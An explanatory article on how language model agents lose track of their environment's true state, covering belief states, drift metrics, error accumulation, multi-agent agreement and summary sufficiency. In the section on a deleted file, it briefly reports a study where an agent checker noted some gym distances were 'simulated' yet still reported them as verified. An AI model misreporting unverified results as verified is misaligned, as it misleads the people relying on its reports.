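# How Language Model Agents Lose Track of the True State of Their Environment, Alone and in Teams

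## The true state, the agents' view of it, and how the gap is measured

A language model agent is a program that lets a large language model (software trained to continue text) choose actions in an environment such as a web shop, a company database or a simulated house. The program shows the model a text, the model writes an action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text. The cycle then repeats. Nearly all the information the agent has is therefore text, such as a transcript of the run, a summary of it, a list of notes, or messages from other agents. Together these form the agent's *textual state*.

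The *true state* of the environment is everything about it at a given moment that affects what happens next, whether or not any agent can see it. The text an agent works from can differ from the true state for ordinary reasons. For example, a customer cancels an order after the agent has looked it up, a summary omits a line, or one agent passes a guess to another as a fact. A lasting difference of this kind is called *state drift*. It matters because an agent that reasons correctly from a wrong view of the environment can still delete the wrong file.

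### The loop and what it leaves out

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the agent as a function. Its input is an opening description of the scene, followed by the reasoning, the action and the environment's reply in words from each step so far. Its output is the next passage of reasoning and the next action. In the set-up of *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), the software around the model, which engineers call a harness, picks the tool calls out of the model's output, runs them, and appends the formatted results to the context. The context is the text that the model receives at its next step, and it contains only the visible history.

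The environment can contain much more than its description shows. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores that Li and colleagues use, the description omits the contents of a closed drawer, but they determine what the agent will find when it opens the drawer. Office software has much more hidden state. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) gives the example of an agent in a company's digital workspace that changes a customer record and gets back the updated record, a success message or an error. Copying the whole workspace into the model's context is generally infeasible because of its size and the agent's lack of access to much of it.

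### Acting on partial observations

The standard mathematical model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It comes from operations research. Papers on language model agents still cite the version in Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, which has six parts:

- a set of states $S$, one of which is the true state at each step;
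- a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a set of observations $\Omega$, the signals an agent can receive;
- observation probabilities $O(s',a,o)$, the chance of receiving observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

The true state is Markov, meaning that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Observations lack this property, as Kaelbling and colleagues show with a robot in an office building. If the robot acts on its latest observation alone, it does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) explains that the latest observation carries less information about the future than the whole history of actions and observations,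 so an agent must in general choose its actions based on that history. For language model agents, the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the record of the interaction as the history and the model's parameters as the policy, the rule that turns histories into actions.

Histories get long. An ideal agent can replace its history with a *belief state*, a probability distribution $b$ over the possible true states, given everything the agent has observed and done. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

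$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state, based on the probabilities of the old states and how the world changes. Multiplying by $O$ then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four cells in a row, numbered from west to east. The third cell is the goal, which the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way; a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent starts with a probability of one third on each ordinary cell, moves east, and does not see the goal. Before that observation, the predicted probability of being at the goal was one third. The observation rules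 the goal out, and rescaling the remaining probabilities gives 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for cells one, two and four. A second move east, again without seeing the goal, gives 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the agent is probably in cell four, even though it has observed only that it was not at the goal after either move.

An ideal agent needs nothing more than this distribution because the past affects the future only through the present true state. A history can therefore help only by carrying information about that state, and the belief state contains all of that information. If two histories lead to the same belief state, any course of action has the same probabilities of later observations and rewards after either history, so a plan that is best after one is also best after the other. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) proves that the best policy based on belief states yields as much reward as the best policy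 based on full histories. It also proves that any step-by-step update that always produces the belief supported by the full history must match Bayes' rule on every belief the agent can reach.

This holds only if the agent computes its belief state properly, which requires correct transition and observation probabilities. A language model agent normally doesn't have these probabilities, and nobody could list all the states of a real workspace. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats an agent's stored notes as a workable approximation of a belief state the agent can't compute. The problem of sufficient summaries is to determine when a shorter text can replace the full history.

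### A cup in the kitchen

Suppose an agent sees a cup in the kitchen, writes "the cup is in the kitchen", and turns to other work. The house has two rooms, a kitchen and a study. At each step there is a 10% chance that someone carries the cup to the other room, out of the agent's sight. Let $p_t$ be the correct probability of "kitchen" after $t$ unseen steps. Either the cup was in the kitchen and stayed, or it was in the study and came back:

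$$p_{t+1}=0.9\,p_t+0.1\,(1-p_t)=0.1+0.8\,p_t$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $p_{t+1}-0.5=0.8\,(p_t-0.5)$, so each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance from even odds. Since $p_0=1$,

$$p_t=0.5\,(1+0.8^t).$$

| Unseen steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct belief in "kitchen" | 100% | 90% | 82% | 76% | 66% | 55% | 51% |
| The note | kitchen | kitchen | kitchen | kitchen | kitchen | kitchen | kitchen |

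After five steps, the correct belief is about 66%. This figure comes from repeating the prediction step of the Bayesian update with no observation to correct it. The written note, however, stays the same until the agent rewrites it. If someone has moved the cup, the agent is working from a *stale view*, which is a value that was correct when the agent read it but that someone or something has since changed.

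The note's guess, "kitchen", remains the likelier room at every step in the table. Kaelbling and colleagues rejected using only the most probable state as the belief state, because an agent needs to know how uncertain it is to decide when to ask for directions or look at a map. Suppose a trip to the wrong room wastes ten minutes and checking a camera takes two. One step after the sighting, going straight to the kitchen wastes one minute on average, so the agent should skip the camera. After three steps, the expected waste is 2.4 minutes, so it should check the camera first. The note is the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell from it whether to check.

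An agent does not need to write percentages. It can work out the 66% from "Cup in the kitchen at step 0", a step counter and the 10% rate. The bare note is not enough because it omits the step.

### Several agents with private observations

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013, dating from 2000) extended the model to teams as the decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. There is still one true state, but the transition probabilities and the shared reward depend on the actions of all the agents. Each agent $i$ receives its own observation $o^i$ and must choose its actions using only its own history of observations.

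In a team, an agent needs more than a distribution over the true state. Whether agent A should go to the kitchen depends on where agent B is about to go, which depends on what B has observed. A has not seen those observations, so A would also need beliefs about B's history, and B would need beliefs about A's.

Complexity theory measures how much harder this makes planning. The problem is to decide whether some policy earns at least a given total reward within a limited number of steps. P contains the problems a computer can solve in time polynomial in the size of the input, and PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. NEXP contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time just to check. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

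| Who observes what | Complexity of planning |
|---|---|
| One agent, true state visible | P-complete |
| One agent, partial observations | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents, private observations, no messages | NEXP-complete |
| Same team, messages possible but perhaps costly | NEXP-complete |
| Same team, free sharing of all observations | PSPACE-complete |
| Free sharing, and the pooled observations reveal the true state | P-complete |

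Bernstein and colleagues proved the result for teams without messages by turning a puzzle about tiling an enormous grid into a game for two agents. Each agent sees one of two randomly chosen positions and names a tile for it without learning the other agent's position. The team incurs a penalty if the two answers could not belong to a single valid tiling. The team can be sure of avoiding penalties only if a valid tiling of the whole grid exists, so any method that can plan for the team can also solve the puzzle. No polynomial-time method can solve the puzzle in general, and Bernstein and colleagues expected exact methods to need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

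The rows on messages come from Pynadath and Tambe's *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011), which shows that when sending messages carries no penalty, no policy beats telling teammates everything. Every agent then has the same pooled history, and the team can plan as if it were one agent with many sensors. This argument fails when messages carry a penalty. Goldman and Zilberstein's *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) also found that adding communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problems studied there. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the whole jump in complexity from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state.

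These are worst-case results about perfect plans, so a particular household chore may still be easy. The assumptions behind the easier case matter more. Pynadath and Tambe assume that every message arrives instantly and correctly, that every agent remembers everything, and that all agents share one correct model of the world. A team of language models that exchanges paraphrases, some late and some wrong, does not meet these assumptions.

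### Putting a number on the gap

A preprint by a single author, *State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents* (2026), supplies a simple distance. The experimenter writes the true state $s_t$ as a list of separate facts, extracts the corresponding facts from the agent's textual state $\hat s_t$, and compares the two line by line:

$$D(s_t,\hat s_t)=\frac{\text{facts missing from the text or wrong in it}}{\text{facts in the true state}}$$

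If the true state has five facts and the text has three of them right, one wrong and one missing, $D$ is 0.4. State drift occurs when $D$ stays above zero over a stretch of steps, and cumulative drift is the sum of $D$ over a whole run. Step-by-step records are needed to tell whether $D$ tends to rise during a run.

$D$ counts missing and wrong facts the same way, although an agent that lacks a value may look it up, while one with a wrong value has no obvious reason to. Invented facts do not change $D$, since the list contains only real ones. It is better to count wrong, missing and invented facts separately where the records allow it.

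Song and Cai (2026), in *World Model Science*, use a distance that also covers quantities and partial matches. They reconstruct the state implied by the agent's interaction log, $z_t$, and the state supported by the benchmark's own records, $z^\star_t$, and then compare them component by component with fixed weights $\omega_k$ that add up to one:

$$e_t=\Big(\sum_k \omega_k\,\big\|z_t^{(k)}-z_t^{\star(k)}\big\|^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

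Fidelity is $1-e_t$. Values of $D$ and $e_t$ can't be compared directly. With two equally weighted facts, one right and one entirely wrong, $D$ is 0.5 and $e_t$ is about 0.71. Song and Cai also include the agent's current plan among the components where a benchmark supports it, so an agent with a perfect picture of the environment could still score as inaccurate if its plan is odd.

### What state drift is not

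A hallucination, in the usual sense, is a false or unsupported statement at one moment. For example, the model writes that the cup is on the roof, then corrects itself when the next observation shows the cup in the kitchen, so $D$ rises for only one step. If the false statement goes into the notes and later steps build on it, the hallucination starts drift.

Forgetting means losing information the agent once had. It can cause drift, but drift also occurs without it. In the cup example, the transcript is complete and each line was true when the agent wrote it. The *State Drift* preprint compared two agents running on Gemma-2b-it, a small open model, one of which kept more of its earlier text. Their drift curves were nearly identical, which the preprint attributes to changes in the environment that neither agent had observed. One small model on two toy tasks cannot settle whether longer contexts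 help in general, but the result does show that an agent can drift with its memory intact. This is easy to check in a log, because if the correct value never appears among the agent's past observations, the agent could not have forgotten it.

A change of goal is harder to spot, because it can produce the same behaviour as a mistake about the state. An agent that walks past the kitchen may have the wrong room in its notes, or it may have stopped trying to get the cup. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tries to separate three failures: misidentifying the state, preferring the wrong outcome, and acting against the available information. The test is a small grid world with a key and a locked door. Probes, which are classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, estimate which state the model represents, and the paper infers which states the model values from its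 past choices. It then checks whether the model's action is consistent with both. The model's input includes the whole grid at every step, so hidden information cannot explain a misidentified state in this experiment. However, the state a model represents in its activations may differ from the one it writes down.

Some errors reflect justified uncertainty. An agent that gives "kitchen" 66% after five steps has made no mistake if the cup turns out to be in the study. The fact-by-fact distance can't distinguish this ideal agent from the note, because the agent also answers "kitchen" when forced to name one room, and both are wrong 34% of the time. A score that takes confidence into account can distinguish them. One such score is the squared difference between the stated probability of "kitchen" and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the cup is in the kitchen and 0 if it is in the study.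 Lower scores are better. The note, read as certainty, scores 0.34 on average, and the correct belief scores 0.22. The remaining 0.22 comes from not having looked, and no way of keeping notes can remove it.

Discarding justified uncertainty can cause drift. Liao and colleagues describe an agent that meets repeated timeouts from a software service and stores "API X failed", though the service may only have been limiting requests temporarily. Because of this note, the agent avoids the service in later sessions and never makes the observation that would correct the note.

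### Agreement and accuracy

*Agreement* is the overlap between agents' beliefs, and *accuracy* is the overlap between a belief and the true state. The Jaccard index can measure both. It is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of items that appear in at least one of them.

Suppose the cup is now in the study, the plate is in the kitchen, the door is locked and the lamp is on. Agents A and B have both noted that the cup and the plate are in the kitchen. A has also noted that the door is locked, and B that the lamp is on. They first exchange all their notes. A then looks in the study and finds the cup. Finally, B repeats that the cup is in the kitchen, and A accepts this.

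| Moment | Agreement | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any messages | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| After exchanging notes | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| After A finds the cup | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| After A gives way to B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Exchanging notes helps by giving each agent a true fact, but it doesn't correct the error they share. Agreement falls when A makes the one observation that corrects the error, and rises when A gives up that correction. An experimenter who tracked only agreement would record the first change as a setback and the second as a recovery.

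Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, apply the Jaccard index to two simulated household robots. For each robot they keep a set $V_i$ of things it has observed directly, and a set $B_i$ that adds whatever its partner's messages have mentioned. The overlap of the $V$ sets reflects shared exploration. Subtracting it from the overlap of the $B$ sets leaves the contribution of dialogue:

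$$\Delta_{\text{align}}=\frac{|B_0\cap B_1|}{|B_0\cup B_1|}-\frac{|V_0\cap V_1|}{|V_0\cup V_1|}$$

This measures agreement between the robots. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also compute a version that leaves out objects neither robot has observed, so that an invented object does not count as shared knowledge. This brings the measure somewhat closer to accuracy, but the sets still list objects without their locations and never shrink, so the score does not change if someone moves the cup after both robots have seen it.

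## Does the gap grow? Step-by-step records of single agents

The more steps an agent takes, the more chances it has to get something wrong. The simplest model of this treats the steps as independent. If each step goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever came before it, the chance of at least one error in $H$ steps is

$$C_{\text{ind}}(H)=1-(1-\varepsilon)^H.$$

With an error rate of 1%, this chance passes one half at step 69. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers this figure only as a baseline. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue that small gains in accuracy are worthwhile on long tasks. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% moves the halfway point to step 693.

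The formula assumes a constant error rate and an agent that never corrects itself. It also counts every error, while state drift consists only of errors that last.

Final scores can't show whether the gap grows either. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents fail more often on longer tasks simply because they have a constant failure rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. Later curve fits pointed to a rate that falls as a task goes on, and Ord accepted this in 2026. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves don't support this conclusion, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half 20%. At the first step the average risk is 10.5%. By the eleventh step most runs on the hard tasks have failed, and the average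 risk among the remaining runs is 3.0%. The average falls although the risk is constant within every task. Zhao proves that the curves researchers usually fit to such data are also compatible with a risk that rises within each task. Experimenters therefore have to record the true state at every step to find out whether the gap grows.

### Comparing an agent's log with the benchmark's records

Song and Cai do this in *World Model Science* for seven environments, comparing the state an agent's log implies with the benchmark's own records. The comparison can cover the agent's plan, progress on the task, beliefs about the environment, broken rules, unresolved uncertainty, accumulated tool errors and remembered observations. In ALFWorld, the beliefs concern rooms and inventory and are checked against the game's log. Song and Cai fixed the extraction rules and the weights before they analysed any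 outcomes, so they could not tune the error $e_t$ or the fidelity $1-e_t$ towards a result. The paper does not name the language model behind the runs, so it is hard to know which agents the results apply to.

Their most useful measure compares the agent's overall picture with the validity of its next action. Let $L_t$ be 1 if the action at step $t$ is allowed in the circumstances and 0 if it isn't. The local-global gap is

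$$\Delta_t = L_t-(1-e_t).$$

On Level 1 of GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, the gap was largest, at 0.857, in steps where agents drew intermediate conclusions. Since $L_t$ cannot exceed 1, average fidelity at those steps was at most 0.143. In the airline part of τ-bench, which simulates a customer-service desk, the gap was between 0.62 and 0.68. An operator who checks only whether each action is permitted could therefore watch a run for a long time without noticing that the agent is wrong about the state of its environment.

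Some of the missing fidelity on GAIA may reflect unfinished work rather than false belief. The reference state comes from the benchmark's answer, which an agent halfway through a question does not have yet. The airline figure is lower but probably more relevant to state drift, because there the agent's beliefs concern bookings that exist in a simulated system.

### Clusters of errors, and where they stop growing

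Song and Cai also tested whether errors are independent. For 64 steps, their baseline is a 13.3% chance of at least one error, which corresponds to $\varepsilon\approx0.0022$, or about one error in 450 steps. In a more informative comparison, on τ-bench's retail tasks, they generated independent errors at the same average rate as the agents' errors. The generated errors were less clustered and formed fewer large "avalanches", their term for unbroken stretches of steps with error above a fixed threshold.

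This clustering rules out independence, but a simple explanation is that uncorrected errors persist. A wrong order number at step 5 will usually still be wrong at step 6. A statistical model that switches between "in error" and "not in error", with a fixed chance of each switch, reproduced more of the clustering than independent errors did. The clusters are therefore only weak evidence that one mistake makes a *new* mistake more likely.

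The gap did not grow without limit in StatefulPuzzle, a simulation in which an agent moves objects between rooms and containers. Song and Cai varied how many layers of dependency connect the facts and measured how far paired runs diverged. Mean divergence was 0.12 with one layer and 1.90 with two. Further layers made almost no difference, and with eight it was 1.91. Divergence levelled off after 7 to 12 steps, depending on the number of layers. The puzzle has a finite number of facts, so divergence had to stop growing eventually, but the runs reached the limit within a dozen steps, which doesn't look like a slow build-up over a long task.

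In ALFWorld, agents escaped an incorrect belief state with probability 0.97, but they also left a successful one with probability 0.82. If these are chances per step, an agent would be right only about 54% of the time in the long run, since $0.97/(0.97+0.82)\approx0.54$.

Several other claims in the paper are weaker. It describes the agents' error cascades in terms of power laws and self-organized criticality, a theory of systems such as sandpiles in which small disturbances occasionally set off very large ones. A pure power law has no typical size and no upper limit, so it would imply that extremely large cascades will eventually occur. But a power law with a cut-off and a lognormal distribution both fitted the retail avalanches better. In StatefulPuzzle, a power-law curve described the growth of divergence better than an exponential curve at two or more layers of dependency, but by less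 than one point on average on the Akaike information criterion, a score for comparing statistical models. Statisticians usually don't favor either model when the difference is under two points.

The largest avalanche grew from 7 to 490 as the runs got longer. But an avalanche's size is the sum of its errors over all its steps, so it can be larger in longer runs even if the error at each step stays the same.

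Stress was also a much better predictor in the laboratory than on the benchmark. When Song and Cai injected stress into StatefulPuzzle, the amount of stress separated collapsing runs from the others almost perfectly, with a score of 0.979 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In the retail tasks, early stress that arose naturally predicted later failure with a score of 0.616, about as well as task difficulty did. Song and Cai acknowledge in their conclusion that the evidence does not support a universal or sharply defined critical regime.

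### The last steps before an invalid action

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026), avoids having to infer beliefs from a log. The agent keeps its picture of the world as a structured record, which a separate model call updates after each observation. The simulator stores the exact true state, so the researchers can compare the two line by line. Besides StatefulPuzzle, the experiments used GraphNav, where the agent finds its way through rooms with keys and switches, and ToolDAG, where each tool needs the outputs of earlier tools.

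The table shows average fidelity for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, in runs that collapsed.

| Environment | 3 steps before the first invalid action | 2 steps before | 1 step before | At the invalid action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatefulPuzzle | 84% | 68% | 51% | 39% |
| GraphNav | 81% | 66% | 52% | 41% |
| ToolDAG | 79% | 63% | 49% | 37% |

GPT-4o mini followed nearly the same path. Across both models and all three environments, a sustained loss of fidelity came before the first invalid action in 71% to 78% of the runs, and at the same step in most of the others. The invalid action came first in at most 3% of runs. This is good evidence that the agents took invalid actions because they had lost track of the state, rather than the reverse. The median warning before an invalid action was only two steps, though.

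Song and Cai selected runs that had collapsed and lined them up by the moment of failure, so a decline towards that moment is partly a result of the selection. These curves therefore do not show that fidelity falls in a typical run. Their experiments do show that the amount an agent has to track matters a great deal. In StatefulPuzzle, Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with a state size of 5 and never with 20 or more. In a finer scan, the drop came at a size of about 14 for Haiku 4.5, 16 for GPT-4o, 19 for GPT-4o mini and 10 for Llama-3 70B.

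Song and Cai conclude that stronger models reach the drop later, but this is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o mini reaching it later than the larger GPT-4o. They chose StatefulPuzzle for their main tests because pilot runs had shown a large drop there, so it isn't a neutral sample of tasks. All four models date from 2024 and 2025, so their limits are weak evidence of where the drop would come for the leading models of late 2026.

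### Does one error lead to the next?

Sinha and colleagues used a simple task to separate new errors from old ones. The model has a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers. In each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The correct total is known throughout. Turn accuracy measures whether the model correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an old mistake carried forward is not counted again.

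Most of the models Sinha and colleagues tested were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of an error-free run. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, they rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history had no errors, which suggests that the length of the context contributed to the decline. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors. Because the researchers inserted these errors themselves, the difficulty of the task cannot explain this further drop, which shows that earlier mistakes caused new ones.

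Earlier mistakes in the history affected larger models too, but not models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Agents built on such models may therefore avoid this particular cause of a growing gap, at least on tasks as simple as addition.

A longer task can also lower accuracy from the beginning. Zhao gave two open reasoning models the same problem at two lengths and compared their answers on the steps the two versions shared. In all four preregistered experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on those shared first steps. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. A higher failure rate on long tasks is therefore not enough to show that the gap grew during the run, since some of the loss can be there from the start.

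### A longer context did not help, but could it have?

*State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents*, the January 2026 preprint that proposed the fact-by-fact distance, makes the strongest claim that drift accumulates. In its first task, an agent goes through a fixed sequence of steps, such as data collection, preprocessing and analysis, and the environment doesn't restate every change. In its second, the agent needs resources that may become unavailable without notice, even if the agent has done nothing.

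The preprint describes a gradual rise in drift, though its figure captions describe drift that emerges early and then persists, which is closer to the early levelling-off in StatefulPuzzle. Because the longer context did not help, the preprint concludes that natural language is a poor medium for representing state. But a longer transcript can't contain changes that neither agent had observed. To test the value of a longer context, an experimenter would have to show the agent a fact early on and then vary whether that fact is still in the context when the agent needs it.

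The unobserved changes also weaken the case against natural language, because an agent with an ideal belief state would have missed them too. The preprint measures coherence by the length of the agent's reasoning. Because the length stayed stable while drift set in, it concludes that good reasoning and a wrong state can coexist, but a model that repeats itself also produces text of a steady length. The preprint also describes the logs as coherent but gives no scores for this. Gemma-2b-it has only about two billion parameters, and it failed every episode of both tasks. With no successes to compare, the results show that a small model's text stayed wrong, but not whether drift caused the failures or the model was simply too weak for the tasks.

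### When the environment itself wears errors down

An older result about belief states partly explains why errors would level off in one environment and pile up in another, which none of these experiments explains. In *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, Boyen and Koller (2013, dating from 1998) studied programs that monitor systems such as freeway traffic. Exact belief states for these systems are too large to store, so the program replaces each one with a simpler approximation, and every replacement adds some error. Boyen and Koller asked whether these errors would eventually make the approximation useless.

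They measured the distance between the correct belief state $b$ and the approximate one $\hat b$ by relative entropy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\hat b)=\sum_s b(s)\ln\frac{b(s)}{\hat b(s)}.$$

This is zero when the two distributions are equal and becomes large when $\hat b$ gives a low probability to something that $b$ considers likely. What happens to the distance depends on how quickly the environment loses the traces of its own past. Take any two starting states, look at where each could lead in one step, and add up the probability that the two sets of outcomes have in common. The mixing rate $\gamma$ is the smallest such overlap for any pair:

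$$\gamma=\min_{s_1,s_2}\sum_{s'}\min\{T(s_1,s'),\,T(s_2,s')\}.$$

In the house where someone moves the cup with a 10% chance per step, a cup that starts in the kitchen has a 0.9 probability of being in the kitchen at the next step and a 0.1 probability of being in the study. For a cup that starts in the study, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The two distributions overlap by $0.1+0.1=0.2$, so $\gamma=0.2$.

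Boyen and Koller proved that when both beliefs go through the same correct prediction step, the distance between them shrinks by at least the fraction $\gamma$. The proof splits each step into two parts. With probability $\gamma$, the environment moves in a way that gives the same prediction from either belief, so only the remaining $1-\gamma$ can preserve the difference. New observations don't undo this shrinkage, because on average they never increase the distance.

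If each update then adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now an amount and not a probability, the expected distance $E_t$ satisfies

$$E_{t+1}\le(1-\gamma)E_t+\varepsilon.$$

The errors from earlier updates shrink at each step, so their sum, $\varepsilon+(1-\gamma)\varepsilon+(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon+\dots$, never exceeds $\varepsilon/\gamma$. For a cup that has a 5% chance of moving at each step, $\gamma=0.1$, so if $\varepsilon=0.02$, the limit is 0.2.

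| Updates | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound with $\gamma=0.1$ | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Simple addition | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The guarantee concerns the distance from the correct belief state, not from the true state. Randomness brings the agent's belief closer to the correct one by making old information worthless. An agent that was wrong about which room the cup was in and an agent that saw it in the right room both end up near even odds. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible observations, so an unlikely sequence of them can leave a much larger error for a while.

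An agent must also apply the prediction step to get the benefit. The note "the cup is in the kitchen" stays the same from one step to the next, so its error does not shrink. Read literally, the note gives zero probability to the cup being in the study. If the correct belief gives that any chance at all, the relative entropy is infinite, and so is the bound. The theorem therefore does not cover an agent that rounds its beliefs to certainties, even if the environment is random enough.

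Connections between facts weaken the protection further. Suppose each of twenty cups has an independent 5% chance of moving. For the house as a whole, $\gamma$ is at most about one ten-millionth, because nearly every cup can be in a different place in the two starting states. If the approximate belief treats the cups as independent, the rate of 0.1 applies again. But if each part of an environment depends on at most $r$ parts and influences at most $q$, the rate that Boyen and Koller guarantee falls to $(\gamma/r)^q$. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $r=q=2$, the rate is 0.0025, and the limit on the error rises from 0.2 to 8.

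### A deleted file stays deleted

Suppose an agent lists the contents of a folder and sees a file called *config*, which a colleague then deletes. In this environment, files continue to exist or stay deleted unless someone acts. The starting states "exists" and "deleted" therefore lead to no common outcome, so $\gamma=0$. The prediction step leaves the agent's belief unchanged, so the belief is as wrong after fifty steps as after one. If further updates add errors about other files, these accumulate as in the lower row of the table.

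Much of what language model agents work with, such as files, database records and sent messages, is like this. The running total in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues is also like this, since one wrong addition shifts every later total unless another error cancels it. The StatefulPuzzle simulator is also deterministic, so the ceiling Song and Cai found there must come from the limited number of facts or from what the agents saw along the way, and can't come from random mixing.

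In such an environment, the agent has to look again. One new listing of the folder removes the error about *config* completely, but checking a different folder does not reduce it. Suppose each update adds 0.02 to the error and a full check every ten steps resets it to zero. The error then peaks at 0.2, the same limit that a mixing rate of 0.1 would have provided without any checks.

Agents don't always correct an error when the record contradicts it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The error that led to failure typically entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run in the larger of their two collections. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 of the 68, no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on, as when a checker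 noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified. Claude annotated the runs, and no human checked how well its annotations agreed with other readers'. Because the study covers only failed runs, it doesn't measure how often agents recover after seeing contradicting evidence, and its figures may be compatible with the quick recoveries in ALFWorld.

Wang and colleagues use a simple probability model with illustrative numbers to show how much recovery could matter. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If agents never recover, about 10% of runs are still active after 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% are still active, even though the chance of picking up an error is the same.

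## What a summary leaves out, and what repeated retelling does to a text

An agent can correct an error only if the text it is working from or its next observation contradicts the error. On long tasks, the contradicting evidence may no longer be in the text. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its context window. When the history outgrows this window, the software around the model replaces the history with a shorter text, usually a summary that the model writes. This is called *compaction*.

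### Two tanks at 50 litres

Suppose a plant has two 100-litre tanks, each containing 50 litres. One is filling at 5 litres a step and the other is draining at the same rate. An agent has read both gauges at every step so far. Compaction then replaces the readings with the sentence "The tank is half full" for each tank. Both sentences are true at that point, but six steps later the tanks contain 80 and 20 litres.

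The agent could have predicted this from the old readings, since a tank that goes from 45 litres to 50 in one step is rising by 5 litres a step. With only the summary, it can't tell the tanks apart, and its best guess for both is still 50 litres, which is off by 30 each time. The rate is part of the true state because it affects what happens next. The agent needs two readings to work out a rate and two events to work out an order, so a summary that keeps only the latest value of everything loses both.

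*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) extends this point to text in general, arguing that different states can produce similar descriptions, so nobody can fully recover how the environment changes from descriptions alone. This is right about the two tanks, but it does not show that language is unable to carry the missing information. A description can include the rate of change, as in "half full and rising by 5 litres a step". In their own case study, Alaswad and colleagues turned the rules of a game, written in ordinary English, into a working simulator.

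### What a sufficient summary has to predict

A summary is *sufficient* if it predicts the future, for every course of action, as well as the full history does. Checking this directly would mean comparing predictions about every possible future. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*, replace this with two conditions on a single step. Let $h$ be the history, $z$ the summary of it, $a$ the next action, $R$ the reward that follows and $z'$ the next summary. The conditions are

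$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid h,a]=\mathbb{E}[R\mid z,a]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr(z'\mid h,a)=\Pr(z'\mid z,a).$$

If an agent can predict the next reward and the next summary as well from the current summary as from the full history, it loses nothing by planning from the summary. The proof works backwards from the end of the task. At the last step, only the reward matters, and the agent can predict it from the summary. At the step before, an action's value is its reward plus the value of the summary it leads to, and the agent can predict both. The same reasoning covers every earlier step.

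Suppose the plant incurs a penalty at each step that depends only on the tank's current level. The summary "50 litres" predicts the current penalty perfectly. But it fails the second condition, because the next summary will be "55 litres" for one tank and "45 litres" for the other, and only the history shows which. A summary can therefore be completely right about the present and still be insufficient. Here, adding the rate at which the level is changing makes it sufficient.

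A sufficient summary can leave out a great deal. If a television flickers in the control room, the agent doesn't have to record or predict the picture, because the picture has no effect on the tanks. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of a machine that wears out unseen between inspections, where the machine's condition at the last inspection and the time since then are a sufficient summary.

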